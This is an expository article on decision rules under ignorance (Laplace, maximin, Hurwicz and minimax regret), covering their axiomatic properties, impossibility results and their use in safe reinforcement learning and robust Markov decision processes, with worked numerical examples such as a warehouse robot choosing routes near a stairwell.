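# Decision Rules Under Ignorance in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Maximin, Hurwicz, Minimax Regret and Laplace

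## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the agent from doing serious damage, whether during training or once people rely on it. Much of the difficulty comes from ignorance. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator do not know exactly how slippery the real floor will be, and people who write a reward function may have failed to capture what they want. Someone must still choose a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, before finding out which conditions hold.

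Decision theorists studied choices with unknown probabilities in the 1940s and 1950s and left four standard rules for making them: maximin, Hurwicz, minimax regret and Laplace. Many safe-learning methods use one of these rules or a close variant, sometimes under another name. The rules can lead to four different choices in the same problem, so it matters which one a method uses.

### Certainty, risk and ignorance

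Decision theorists sort choices by what the chooser knows. Under certainty, every option leads to a known outcome. That does not make the choice easy: a driver who wants the shortest tour of 48 cities knows all the distances and still faces an astronomical number of routes. Under risk, each option can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities, and the usual advice is to maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. Under ignorance, the chooser can list the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. (Older texts often say "uncertainty" for this last case.)

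*Decisions under Ignorance* counts an agent as ignorant only if it lacks even subjective probabilities for the possible states of nature. Someone who has no statistics but has a firm hunch that one state is 70% likely is therefore not ignorant in this sense, and can treat the problem as one of risk.

Some theorists doubt that anyone needs to be ignorant of the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage came to hold that a consistent person has personal probabilities for everything, and that simple hypothetical bets can bring them out. Sinn (1980) describes this as the most widely accepted approach but complains that it leaves open which probabilities the decision maker should assess. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) similarly concedes that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many such judgments in practice. The complaint applies more strongly to a learning system, which has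 no hunches beyond those its designers build in. The four rules are for designers who don't trust their own probabilities enough to maximize the expected result.

### From a decision process to a table

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state *s*, which for a robot might include its position and load. The agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives a numerical reward that depends on the transition. P is called the transition function, or the "dynamics". "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history provides no further information about the next state.

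A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Designers compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all runs. If they know the transition function and the reward function, picking the policy with the highest expected return is a decision under risk. Finding that policy may take enormous computing power, but the objective is clear.

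The problem arises when the process itself is uncertain. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel but loses 100 if it falls down a stairwell instead. The short route runs past the stairs, where the robot falls in 1% of trips on a dry floor and 30% on a wet one. The long route is safe but loses 6 points for the extra time. Without discounting, the short route has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on a dry floor and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on a wet one.

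| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8.9 | −23 |
| Long route | 4 | 4 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

In the general form of the problem, each row is a policy and each column is a *world*, one full possibility for whatever is unknown. (Decision theorists say "state of nature", but "state" already has another meaning in reinforcement learning.) The entry J(π, *w*) is the expected return of policy π in world *w*. This expectation already accounts for the chance of slipping, so the ignorance is only about which column is the true one. The *uncertainty set* is the collection of worlds that the designers treat as possible. It may also contain probability distributions over worlds, each with its own column.

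Columns can differ in their dynamics, as they do for the robot. In other problems the dynamics are known but the reward function is uncertain, so each column stands for one reward function the designers might have meant. These candidate reward functions need a common scale before any of the four rules makes sense, because multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change the best policy in its own column but can change every comparison between columns. Researchers who train agents in simulators often let a whole training level vary, such as the layout of a maze or the shape of a race track. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) gives the simulator a set of free parameters and treats each setting as one column of a decision table.

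Such a table is too large to write out for a real problem. With 20 states and four actions there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion, and there may be a continuum of possible worlds. Learning algorithms search the table indirectly, and the details of the search can make the underlying rule hard to see. But we can still ask which row any method would choose from the full table.

### The four rules

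The **Laplace rule** gives every world the same probability and maximizes the average. With *n* worlds, the score of a policy is

(1/*n*) × the sum of J(π, *w*) over all worlds *w*.

Laplace's rule treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence that one is likelier than another. Jacob Bernoulli formulated this principle of insufficient reason, though the rule is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, and Sinn defends it as the wise course under complete ignorance. The rule's weakness is that its answer can depend on which quantity the designer uses to describe the possibilities. If a road's friction is unknown, for example, a uniform distribution over friction is not uniform over braking distance, which varies with the inverse of friction, yet ignorance about one is surely ignorance about the other.

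The **maximin rule** scores each policy by its worst result,

min over *w* of J(π, *w*),

and selects the policy with the highest score. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who introduced it in the 1940s and made it central to his 1950 book on statistical decisions. Wald worked with losses instead of gains, which is why many texts say "minimax" for the same rule. He offered little in its defence: according to Savage, he remarked only that it might appeal to some people. A popular reading treats the choice as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the worst world for it. With a real opponent that is sensible. A floor, however, does not get wet in order to spite the robot. And the caution can be expensive. Between a policy that earns 0 or 100 depending on the world and one that earns 1 in both, maximin selects the sure 1, and it would do the same if the 1 shrank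 to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in a three-page discussion paper of February 1951, whose history *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts. The **Hurwicz rule** takes a fixed weight β between 0 and 1 and scores each policy by

β × (its best result) + (1 − β) × (its worst result).

At β = 0 the Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin, and at β = 1 only the best case counts. (Some authors put the parameter on the worst case instead and call it a pessimism index, so it is worth checking which convention a formula uses.) A designer can choose β by finding the sure payoff *x* that they consider exactly as good as a policy that yields 0 in one world and 1 in the other, then setting β = *x*. The robot's short route beats the long one only if β is above about 0.85, which few people would accept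 next to a stairwell. However, the rule uses only a policy's best and worst payoffs. With a hundred worlds, a policy that earns 1 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last therefore gets the same score as a policy that earns 1 in only one world and 0 in the rest.

The **minimax-regret rule** looks at shortfalls instead of returns. The regret of a policy in a world is

R(π, *w*) = (the best expected return any available policy achieves in *w*) − J(π, *w*),

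and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret over all worlds is smallest. Most authors credit it to a 1951 paper by Savage, and Sinn adds Jürg Niehans, who published it in 1948. Savage was modest about the matter, writing that little originality was due to him because Wald had "more than foreshadowed the idea". He also disliked the word "regret" and preferred "loss". (Reinforcement learning has another use for the word: the reward an agent forgoes in total while it is still learning. That is a different quantity.)

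Savage wanted to change Wald's rule mainly because a person who follows maximin on plain payoffs may have to ignore a free observation, however relevant it is. He also had a practical argument for using regret instead. If an act's largest possible regret is small, its defender can tell anyone who recommends another act that this one can lose at most that much relative to the best act, and that the alternative has no such guarantee. The argument works only if the bound is small compared with what is at stake, which Savage expected mainly where observations are easy to obtain.

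### One table, four answers

The long route wins under Laplace, maximin and minimax regret in the robot's table, so that example does not distinguish the rules well. In the four-by-four example on the left of the table below, a different option wins under each of the four rules. This example comes from John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of such rules for the RAND Corporation. The right-hand columns show the quantities that the rules compare.

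| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **1.25** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **4** | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | **1** |

Policy 1 is the Laplace choice because it has the highest average. Policy 2 is the maximin choice because it is the only one that never falls to 0. Under the Hurwicz rule, with weight β on the best case, the policies score 2β, 1, 4β and 3β, so policy 3 has the highest score whenever β is above 1/4. Regret is measured from the best entry in each column, and these are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Policy 4 is the minimax regret choice because it falls short of them by exactly 1 in every world, while each of the other policies falls short by 2 or more in at least one world.

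Milnor's example is extreme, and the disagreement can look quite different in a less tidy table. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, works through an investor's choice among stocks under three economic scenarios. One stock pays 22, 76 or 25, depending on the scenario. It wins under the Laplace rule and under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights. It comes within one unit of winning under maximin (its worst payoff is 22, against 23 for the winner) and under minimax regret (its largest regret is 27, against 26 for the winner). Despite these narrow margins, the maximin choice pays only 25 in the scenario where this stock pays 76. Maximin ignores that 51-unit difference because it compares only the worst payoffs, which differ by one unit.

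Another assumption in Milnor's table is that the agent must commit to a single row. It could instead draw a row at random before it starts, which would make its expected return in each world a weighted average of the rows' returns. Randomizing never helps under the Laplace rule, because an average cannot exceed its largest term, but it can help under the other rules that start from a worst case. Savage's simplest example is an even-money bet on an event of unknown probability. Taking the bet and refusing it each have a largest regret of 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss reduces it to 1/2. In Milnor's table, a coin toss between policies 1 and 3 yields (1, 3, 0, 0.5). Its largest regret is 1, the same as for policy 4, but it does better than policy 4 in world 4 and no worse in the others. Savage would have broken that tie by excluding policy 4, because he restricted the choice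 to options that no other option dominates.

### Ignorance is usually partial

The textbook versions of these rules assume total ignorance, meaning that the chooser knows only which worlds are possible. Learning systems usually know more, because they have data. Denœux describes an intermediate condition, in which a person knows for sure that the truth lies in some subset of the possibilities and knows nothing more. Many safe-learning methods assume something close to this. They use data to shrink the uncertainty set and then apply a rule for ignorance to what remains.

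How far the engineers narrow the set of possible worlds can matter more than which rule they use. Suppose they fence off the stairwell, send the robot past it 200 times on the floor where it will work, and see it slip three times. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If every value in that interval counts as a possible world, the worst case for the short route is now 10 − 110 × 0.043, or about 5.3 points. This is more than the 4 points for the long route, so the maximin choice switches to the short one. But with a 99.9% interval, the upper end would be about 6.8% and the worst case about 2.5 points, so the maximin choice would switch back to the long route. The data and the rule are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the confidence level, which is itself a judgment about probability.

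Maximin also ignores how well each slipping rate in the set fits the data, even though three slips in 200 trips fit a rate of 1.5% far better than one of 4.3%. Savage gave a blunter example in the 1950s, an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Applying the minimax-regret rule as though nothing were known leads to tossing a coin over whether to take the bet. Savage expected his readers to see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment, since they knew something about the event even without an agreed probability for it.

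For this reason, learning methods rarely match one of the four rules exactly. A method may apply maximin over a set built from data, or it may maximize an average under a distribution that is neither uniform nor really trusted. Such mixtures also exist in decision theory, where most of the methods in Denœux's review combine a rule for ignorance with expected utility.

Authors also differ in how explicitly they state their rule. Jiang names insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret, and compares average profit with regret for an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. With equal probabilities, the medium order is best, with an average profit of $400 compared with $383 for the large order. By minimax regret, the large order is best, because its largest regret is $200 compared with $250 for the medium order. Jiang then chooses minimax regret as the basis for training,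 arguing that equal probabilities may give weight to worlds that hardly ever occur and that maximin tends to make agents too cautious. Other papers in the field usually call their approach "robust", "pessimistic" or "conservative" without stating the rule. Readers then have to infer it from how the formula that the algorithm maximizes combines payoffs from different possible worlds.

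## The axioms, and which rule breaks which

Each of the four rules gives a strange answer in some decision table. To find out when, decision theorists write down axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable ranking of options should meet, and check which rules meet them. The table below shows Milnor's results for ten axioms. In each column, the rule is the only one that meets all the axioms marked "defining". "Holds" means that the rule also meets the axiom, but Milnor did not need it to single out the rule.

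| Axiom (Milnor's name, if different) | In plain words | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all options, with ties allowed but no cycles | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the options or the worlds changes nothing | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every world ranks higher | defining | defining | defining | defining |
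| Continuity | If payoffs move gradually toward a limit and the ranking stays the same on the way, it does not reverse at the limit | holds | defining | defining | defining |
| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number, or adding one number to all of them, changes nothing | holds | holds | defining | holds |
| Menu independence (row adjunction) | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | defining | defining | defining | fails |
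| Shift invariance (column linearity) | Adding a constant to every payoff in one world changes nothing | defining | fails | fails | defining |
| Split invariance (column duplication) | Dividing a world into two identical copies changes nothing | fails | defining | defining | defining |
| Hedging axiom (convexity) | An even random mix of two equally good options is not worse than either | holds | defining | fails | defining |
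| Special row adjunction | Adding an option that is not the sole best in any world does not change the ranking of the others | holds | holds | holds | defining |

The Hurwicz column is for weights β above 0, where the rule differs from maximin.

Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates Milnor's results for Laplace, maximin and Hurwicz as formal theorems. The Laplace theorem shows that only the Laplace rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, menu independence and shift invariance together. Because that rule fails split invariance, no rule can satisfy all ten axioms.

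### Four reversals

How much an axiom violation matters depends on the cases where it occurs, so the examples below use numbers. A = (8, 0) means that option A has an expected return of 8 in world 1 and 0 in world 2.

Minimax regret breaks menu independence. Suppose the agent must choose between A = (8, 0) and B = (4, 3). The best available returns are 8 and 3, so A's largest regret is 3, B's is 4, and A wins. Now add C = (0, 10). The best return in world 2 rises to 10, which pushes A's largest regret up to 10 and B's up to 7. C's is 8. B now wins, although C, the only thing that changed, is not the choice either time. (This assumes that the agent must commit to one option. A fair coin toss between A and C has expected returns of (4, 5), which is as good as B in world 1 and better in world 2.)

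The axiom assumes that the new option carries no information, which is true of C. But if a warehouse robot's software offers the command "call for a mop" only when a sensor detects water, the command's appearance is evidence about the floor, and changing route is sensible.

Computing regret for two options at a time and ignoring the rest does not repair the rule, because the comparisons can form a cycle that leaves no best option. This happens with the payoffs (10, 3, 0), (0, 8, 3) and (5, 0, 9). The first option beats the second, with a largest regret of 5 against 10. The second beats the third, 6 against 8, and the third beats the first, 5 against 9.

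Maximin breaks shift invariance. Between A = (8, 2) and B = (3, 4), it selects B, whose worst return is 3. Suppose the agent receives 5 extra points in world 2 whatever it does. The options become (8, 7) and (3, 9), and maximin now selects A, whose worst return is 7 against 3 for B. The bonus seems irrelevant to the choice because the agent gets it either way. A defender of maximin can reply that the bonus changed which world is dangerous. World 2 now gives a high return under either option, so a cautious agent should attend to world 1, where A is much better. This describes the rule fairly, but it also shows how heavily maximin relies on comparing payoffs across worlds. Regret avoids that comparison, because the bonus raises the best available return in world 2 by the same 5 points and cancels out. The Hurwicz rule also breaks shift invariance. With β = 0.1, B leads by 3.1 to 2.6 before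 the bonus, and A leads by 7.1 to 3.6 after it.

Laplace breaks split invariance. The example in the next table comes from Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022).

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | Average over two worlds | Copy of world 2 | Average over three worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | **5** | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | **5** |

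The Laplace rule selects option 1 when the designer lists two worlds, but option 2 if the designer splits world 2 into two worlds with the same payoffs. The warehouse robot has the same problem. With one dry floor and one wet floor, the rule selects the long route. If the designers list six kinds of dry floor that all behave alike, along with the wet floor, the short route past the stairs averages (6 × 8.9 − 23)/7, or about 4.3, and beats the long route's 4, even though nobody has learned anything new about the floor.

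The Hurwicz rule breaks the hedging axiom. With a weight of 1/2 on the best case, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0) each score 1/2. A fair coin toss between them gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), which scores only 1/4, even though the agent ends up doing either A or B. The mix scores less because it halves the best expected return while the worst stays at 0. It is hard to see what purpose this would serve in a machine, though it could be defended as an optimist's preference for keeping a large prize possible.

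### Ties that should not be ties

Milnor's strong domination applies only when one option is better than another in every world. The stronger strict dominance axiom also requires an option to rank higher if it is never worse and is better in at least one world. A single table is enough to show that maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret all fail this axiom.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
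|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

A is as good as B in worlds 1 and 3 and better in world 2. Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz (at any weight) still rank them equally. Laplace ranks A higher, because A's average is 5 and B's is about 3.7. Minimax regret produces the tie only because C is also an option. With only A and B, A has no regret in any world and ranks higher.

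Designers can remove dominated options before applying a rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that researchers essentially agree on doing so, provided that finding these options takes no effort. But this repair works only for exact ties. If B's return in world 1 rises from 0 to 0.001, A no longer dominates B, and maximin chooses B even though it is 4 points worse in world 2. A rule that combines maximin with strict dominance therefore breaks continuity, because it prefers B after any positive increase but prefers A when the increase is zero.

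### Why only the extremes count

The axioms that maximin and the Hurwicz rule satisfy are very restrictive together, though each looks harmless alone. Suppose a rule meets ordering, symmetry, menu independence and split invariance, and never ranks an option below another that it equals or beats in every world. Then the rule can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. Hurwicz proved this at the end of 1951 and later improved the theorem with the economist Kenneth Arrow.

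*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof. With payoffs of 0 and 1 it runs as follows.

1. With two worlds, (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ only in the labels of the worlds, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Split the first world in two. By split invariance, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are equally good.
3. Relabel the worlds of the second option. By symmetry, (1, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 1) is too.
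4. Any option (0, *x*, 1) with *x* between 0 and 1 is at least as good as (0, 0, 1) and at most as good as (0, 1, 1). Those two are equal, so the value of *x* makes no difference.

Every rule that satisfies these axioms, not only the Hurwicz rule, is therefore indifferent between success in one world out of a hundred and success in ninety-nine.

Adding the hedging axiom and continuity makes the best payoff irrelevant too. The options (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good by symmetry, and an even mix of them is (0, 4, 4). The hedging axiom makes the mix at least as good as either. Since only the worst and best payoffs count, any option with a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 4 is at least as good as one with 0 and 8. Repeating the argument lowers the best payoff to 2, then 1, and so on, and by continuity a sure 0 is at least as good as (0, 0, 8). This leaves maximin. Its pessimism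 follows from the axioms in combination, though none of them states it.

This derivation has a gap that matters when some worlds are harsher than others. The proof uses symmetry to move payoffs between worlds, which makes sense only if the same payoffs are possible in each. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an example with a bad world where only 0 and 1 are possible and a good world where only 10, 20 and 25 are. Maximin ranks (1, 10) above (0, 20), giving up 10 points in the good world to gain 1 in the bad one. But a rule that ignores the bad world and applies maximin to the good one also meets all of Milnor's axioms, and it ranks (0, 20) higher. Puppe and Schlag restore the uniqueness of maximin by assuming that payoff ranges overlap across worlds and adding a further axiom. If every policy does badly on ice and well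 on dry concrete, Milnor's axioms alone don't justify choosing a policy by its performance on ice.

### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

The most influential objection to the Laplace rule is that its results depend on how the designer divides up the worlds. The game theorist Ken Binmore considers split invariance indispensable and rejects the rule for violating it. Gustafsson replies that this objection would rule out too much, because no rule can combine split invariance with menu independence, strict dominance, transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) and a mild form of symmetry. The symmetry condition requires two options to be equally good when they are the only ones available and differ only by a swap of payoffs between two worlds, neither of which the agent considers more probable.

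The proof needs three options.

1. With two worlds, let X = (2, 1) and Y = (1, 2). Swapping the worlds turns one into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Split world 2. The options become X = (2, 1, 1) and Y = (1, 2, 2), and by split invariance they are still equally good.
3. Add Z = (2, 2, 1). By menu independence, X and Y remain equally good.
4. Now consider Y and Z without X. Swapping worlds 1 and 3 turns (1, 2, 2) into (2, 2, 1), so by symmetry Y and Z are equally good. By menu independence, this remains true when X is present.
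5. By transitivity, X and Z are equally good. But Z = (2, 2, 1) is never worse than X = (2, 1, 1) and is better in the second world, so by strict dominance Z must be better. This is a contradiction.

Every rule for ignorance therefore violates at least one axiom on the list. Laplace violates split invariance, maximin and Hurwicz violate strict dominance, and minimax regret violates both strict dominance and menu independence. Refinements that fix one violation introduce another. Leximin, for example, breaks ties between worst payoffs by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. It satisfies strict dominance, but it ranks X and Y equally in step 1 and Y higher in step 2, so it violates split invariance.

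Binmore could reply that his axioms are consistent and include only the weaker dominance condition, which applies when one option is better than another in every world. That reply will satisfy anyone who doesn't mind a few unjustified ties. Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem makes it look less attractive, because a rule that satisfies the other axioms and never ranks an option below one it equals or beats in every world must ignore everything between the best case and the worst. On balance, the objection to Laplace is now a much weaker reason to prefer maximin or Hurwicz, but it is still a good reason to ask who drew up a list of worlds before averaging over it.

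Gustafsson does not claim to have solved that second problem. Merging two worlds whenever each available option has the same payoff in both is a natural idea, but it breaks menu independence. In the earlier example, the merged table gives option 1 the higher average, 5 against 4. Adding a poor third option that pays (0, 0, 1) makes the two copies of world 2 differ, so they count separately and option 2 wins. Gustafsson's alternative is to distinguish two worlds if any *possible* option would have different outcomes in them, but he expects this to vastly increase the number of worlds.

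Designers can also avoid this result by assigning probabilities to the worlds. If they consider the two original worlds equally likely, the probabilities after the split are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Worlds 1 and 3 are then not equally likely, so the symmetry condition does not apply in step 4 and the proof stops there. Under ignorance, there are no probabilities to divide, so this solution is unavailable. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) relates the failures of minimax regret to the more general result that a decision maker who satisfies a set of reasonable axioms, first given by Savage in 1954, must act as though maximizing expected utility under some subjective probabilities.

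### Maximin over probability distributions

Between one trusted distribution and none at all lies a compromise that many learning methods resemble. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser has an uncertainty set 𝒫 of probability distributions over worlds, and scores each policy by

min over *p* in 𝒫 of the sum of *p*(*w*) × J(π, *w*) over all worlds *w*.

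If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the score is the policy's ordinary expected utility. If 𝒫 contains every distribution, the minimum comes from a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's worst world, so the score is the same as under maximin.

The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires an agent that prefers F to G to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option H. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when H has the same payoff in every world, a condition called certainty independence.

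Suppose the probability of world 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. Then F = (8, 0) has a lowest expected value of 2, and G = (3, 3) has 3, so G is better. Mixing each evenly with a constant 6 turns F into (7, 3), with a lowest expected value of 4, and G into a constant 4.5, so G is still better. But mixing each evenly with H = (0, 8) turns F into (4, 4), with an expected value of 4 under every distribution, and G into (1.5, 5.5), whose expected value falls to 2.5 when world 1 has a probability of 3/4. F is now better, because H is high exactly where F is low.

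This is the same failure of shift invariance, because mixing evenly with (0, 8) is the same as adding 8 to every payoff in world 2 and then halving everything. Whether it counts as a fault depends on one's view of hedging. A person who does not trust any single distribution has a reason to value H more when holding F than when holding G, and full independence rules out acting on that reason.

Maxmin expected utility satisfies menu independence, which means that removing an action cannot change the order of the others. Minimax regret violates this axiom. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) illustrates the difference with a player, Ida, who believes that her opponent will take a certain action with a probability between 0.25 and 1. If she minimizes her largest expected regret over those distributions, three of her four actions tie, but removing one of the three breaks the tie between the other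 two.

Like plain maximin, both versions ignore how well each possibility fits the data. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities* gives each distribution a weight and multiplies its expected regret by that weight before taking the maximum. In one of its examples, two options each have a maximum weighted regret of 10,000, and an even mix of them has a maximum of 7,500.

### Menus or mixtures

Puppe and Schlag start from six axioms that both maximin and minimax regret satisfy: ordering, symmetry, strong domination, the hedging axiom, continuity and split invariance. Assuming that payoff ranges overlap, they show that maximin is the only rule that satisfies these six plus full menu independence and certainty independence, while minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the six plus full independence and a weaker menu axiom. A designer who accepts the six therefore has to decide whether it is worse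 for a choice to depend on unchosen options or on unavoidable side payments.

Puppe and Schlag, following the statistician Herman Chernoff, read independence as a condition on risks that the agent cannot influence. For example, a coin toss might decide whether the robot makes its trip, and if it does not, its payoff depends only on the floor. The robot's route matters only if the trip goes ahead, so the possible cancellation should not affect which route is better. This version of the condition is more persuasive than the bare statement about adding constants to columns, which Puppe and Schlag think has little intuitive appeal.

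In 2011, the econometrician Jörg Stoye gave eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, both for choices in general and for statistical decisions, where each option is a plan that turns data into an action. The axioms describe what the agent chooses from each menu and do not require one ranking that holds across menus. His menu axiom, *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*, applies when at least one old option is still among the best in every world after new options are added. The agent must then keep all its earlier choices or drop all of them, and may not choose an old option it had previously rejected. The axiom does not apply to adding C = (0, 10), because C is the only best option in world 2. If C had been (0, 3), the best returns would have stayed at 8 and 3, and the agent would still have chosen A. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses Stoye's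 axiom unchanged to build a version of minimax regret that is consistent over time.

The weakened axiom at least protects the choice from decoys, which are inferior options added to make another option look good. A rule called maximin safety, from *Maximin Safety* (2015), lacks that protection. It measures each option from the *worst* available payoff in each world and maximizes the smallest margin. Under this rule, A = (8, 0) and B = (4, 3) tie with a smallest margin of 0, because each has the worst available payoff in one world. Adding the decoy (3, 0), which is no better than A or B in either world, raises B's smallest margin to 1 and leaves A's at 0, so the rule now picks B. The decoy has no effect under minimax regret.

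Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2000), study an agent that knows only which worlds are possible and has a fixed action for each such set of worlds. They prove that maximin can reproduce the agent's behaviour under some assignment of values to actions and worlds exactly when minimax regret can do so under some other assignment. One direction follows from using the negative of each regret as the value, because maximin then makes the same choices as minimax regret. Someone who sees an agent's actions but not its values therefore cannot tell which of the two rules it follows. In reinforcement learning the returns are usually given, so the rules can be distinguished, but a designer who redefines the reward may switch from one to the other without noticing.

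Brafman and Tennenholtz also identify a property that such behaviour shares. If the agent takes an action when it knows the true world is in one set, and takes the same action when it knows the true world is in a second set, it must also take that action when it knows only that the true world is in at least one of them. For an agent with two actions and no ties, this property is enough to guarantee that a maximin representation exists. The property seems less reasonable when the sets overlap. In their example, Alex likes only Swiss chocolate, but he will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is either Swiss or French, either Swiss or American, and so on for each of five other countries. He must then also eat a bar that could come from any of the six countries. The possibility that the bar is Swiss is enough for him to eat it, however many of the other countries it might come from. Laplace has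 the property only for sets that do not overlap.

### Judging a rule by its results

The economist Charles Manski thinks decision theory shouldn't start from axioms. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates axiomatic from consequentialist theory. Axiomatic theory starts from conditions on choices and derives a rule that fits them. Consequentialist theory starts from a welfare function, a list of options and a list of possible worlds, and evaluates a rule by how well its choices turn out. Manski takes the consequentialist approach and favours minimax regret, because regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best one possible.

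His main illustration is a choice between an old medical treatment that cures between 50% and 60% of patients and a new one that cures between 40% and 90%. Maximin compares the worst cases, 50% and 40%, and selects the old treatment. Minimax regret selects the new one, because the old treatment could fall short by as much as 90 − 50 = 40 points and the new one by at most 60 − 40 = 20. If a planner can divide the patients, minimax regret gives the new treatment to 40/(40 + 20), or two thirds of them, which reduces the largest shortfall to about 13 points. Maximin still gives everyone the old treatment. Dividing the patients limits the loss whichever treatment is better, but guarantees that some patients receive the worse one.

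Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that maximin can lead to the same choice whatever the results of a clinical trial. Suppose an old treatment has a known cure rate and nothing is known about a new one. However well the new treatment does in the trial, a bad treatment could have done as well by luck, and switching to it would do harm, so maximin always selects the old one. Minimax regret also counts the harm of passing up a good treatment, so the trial results can change the choice.

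*Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that obeying menu independence is not a virtue in itself. Even when several options tie for the smallest maximum regret, at least one of them is generally undominated, so the planner need not choose a dominated option. This is a good answer for a planner who chooses once from a fixed list. It is less reassuring for an engineering team that keeps adding candidate policies, because adding a candidate can change which of the older ones the team deploys, even if the team never deploys the new one.

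Dominitz and Manski see intelligence in the choice of which worlds to consider, and they do not treat any criterion as more intelligent than the others. They point out that too small a set of worlds makes some actions look dominated when they are not. If the warehouse robot's designers leave out the wet floor, only one world remains, and in it the long route earns 4 and the short route 8.9. Removing dominated options, the one step on which nearly everyone agrees, then deletes the long, safe route before any of the four rules is applied.

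## Robust Markov decision processes: maximin over transition models

In a robust Markov decision process, the designers know the reward function but not the exact transition function. They choose an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions and look for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of J(π, *P*).

A robust Markov decision process applies the maximin rule to a table with one column for each transition function. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973, but much of the later work builds on two papers from the early 2000s. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) names the rule directly, saying "we adopt a maximin approach". *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) minimizes the largest expected cost, which is equivalent. Both papers start from the problem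 that engineers estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if the estimates are slightly wrong.

The method's main appeal is its guarantee that the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value if the true transition function is in 𝒫. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) make this guarantee statistical. If a set built from past observations contains the true function with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least 95% probability.

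### One choice under the four rules

Suppose a courier robot can take a short route, which earns 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is blocked, or a long route, which always earns 6. The engineers know only that the short route is open with a probability *p* between 0.5 and 0.95. Each value of *p* is a world, and the short route's expected return, 10*p*, ranges from 5 to 9.5.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
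|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst return) | 5 | 6 | Long |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1 | 3.5 | Short |
| Laplace (average over *p*) | 7.25 | 6 | Short |
| Hurwicz, weight 0.3 on the best case | 6.35 | 6 | Short |

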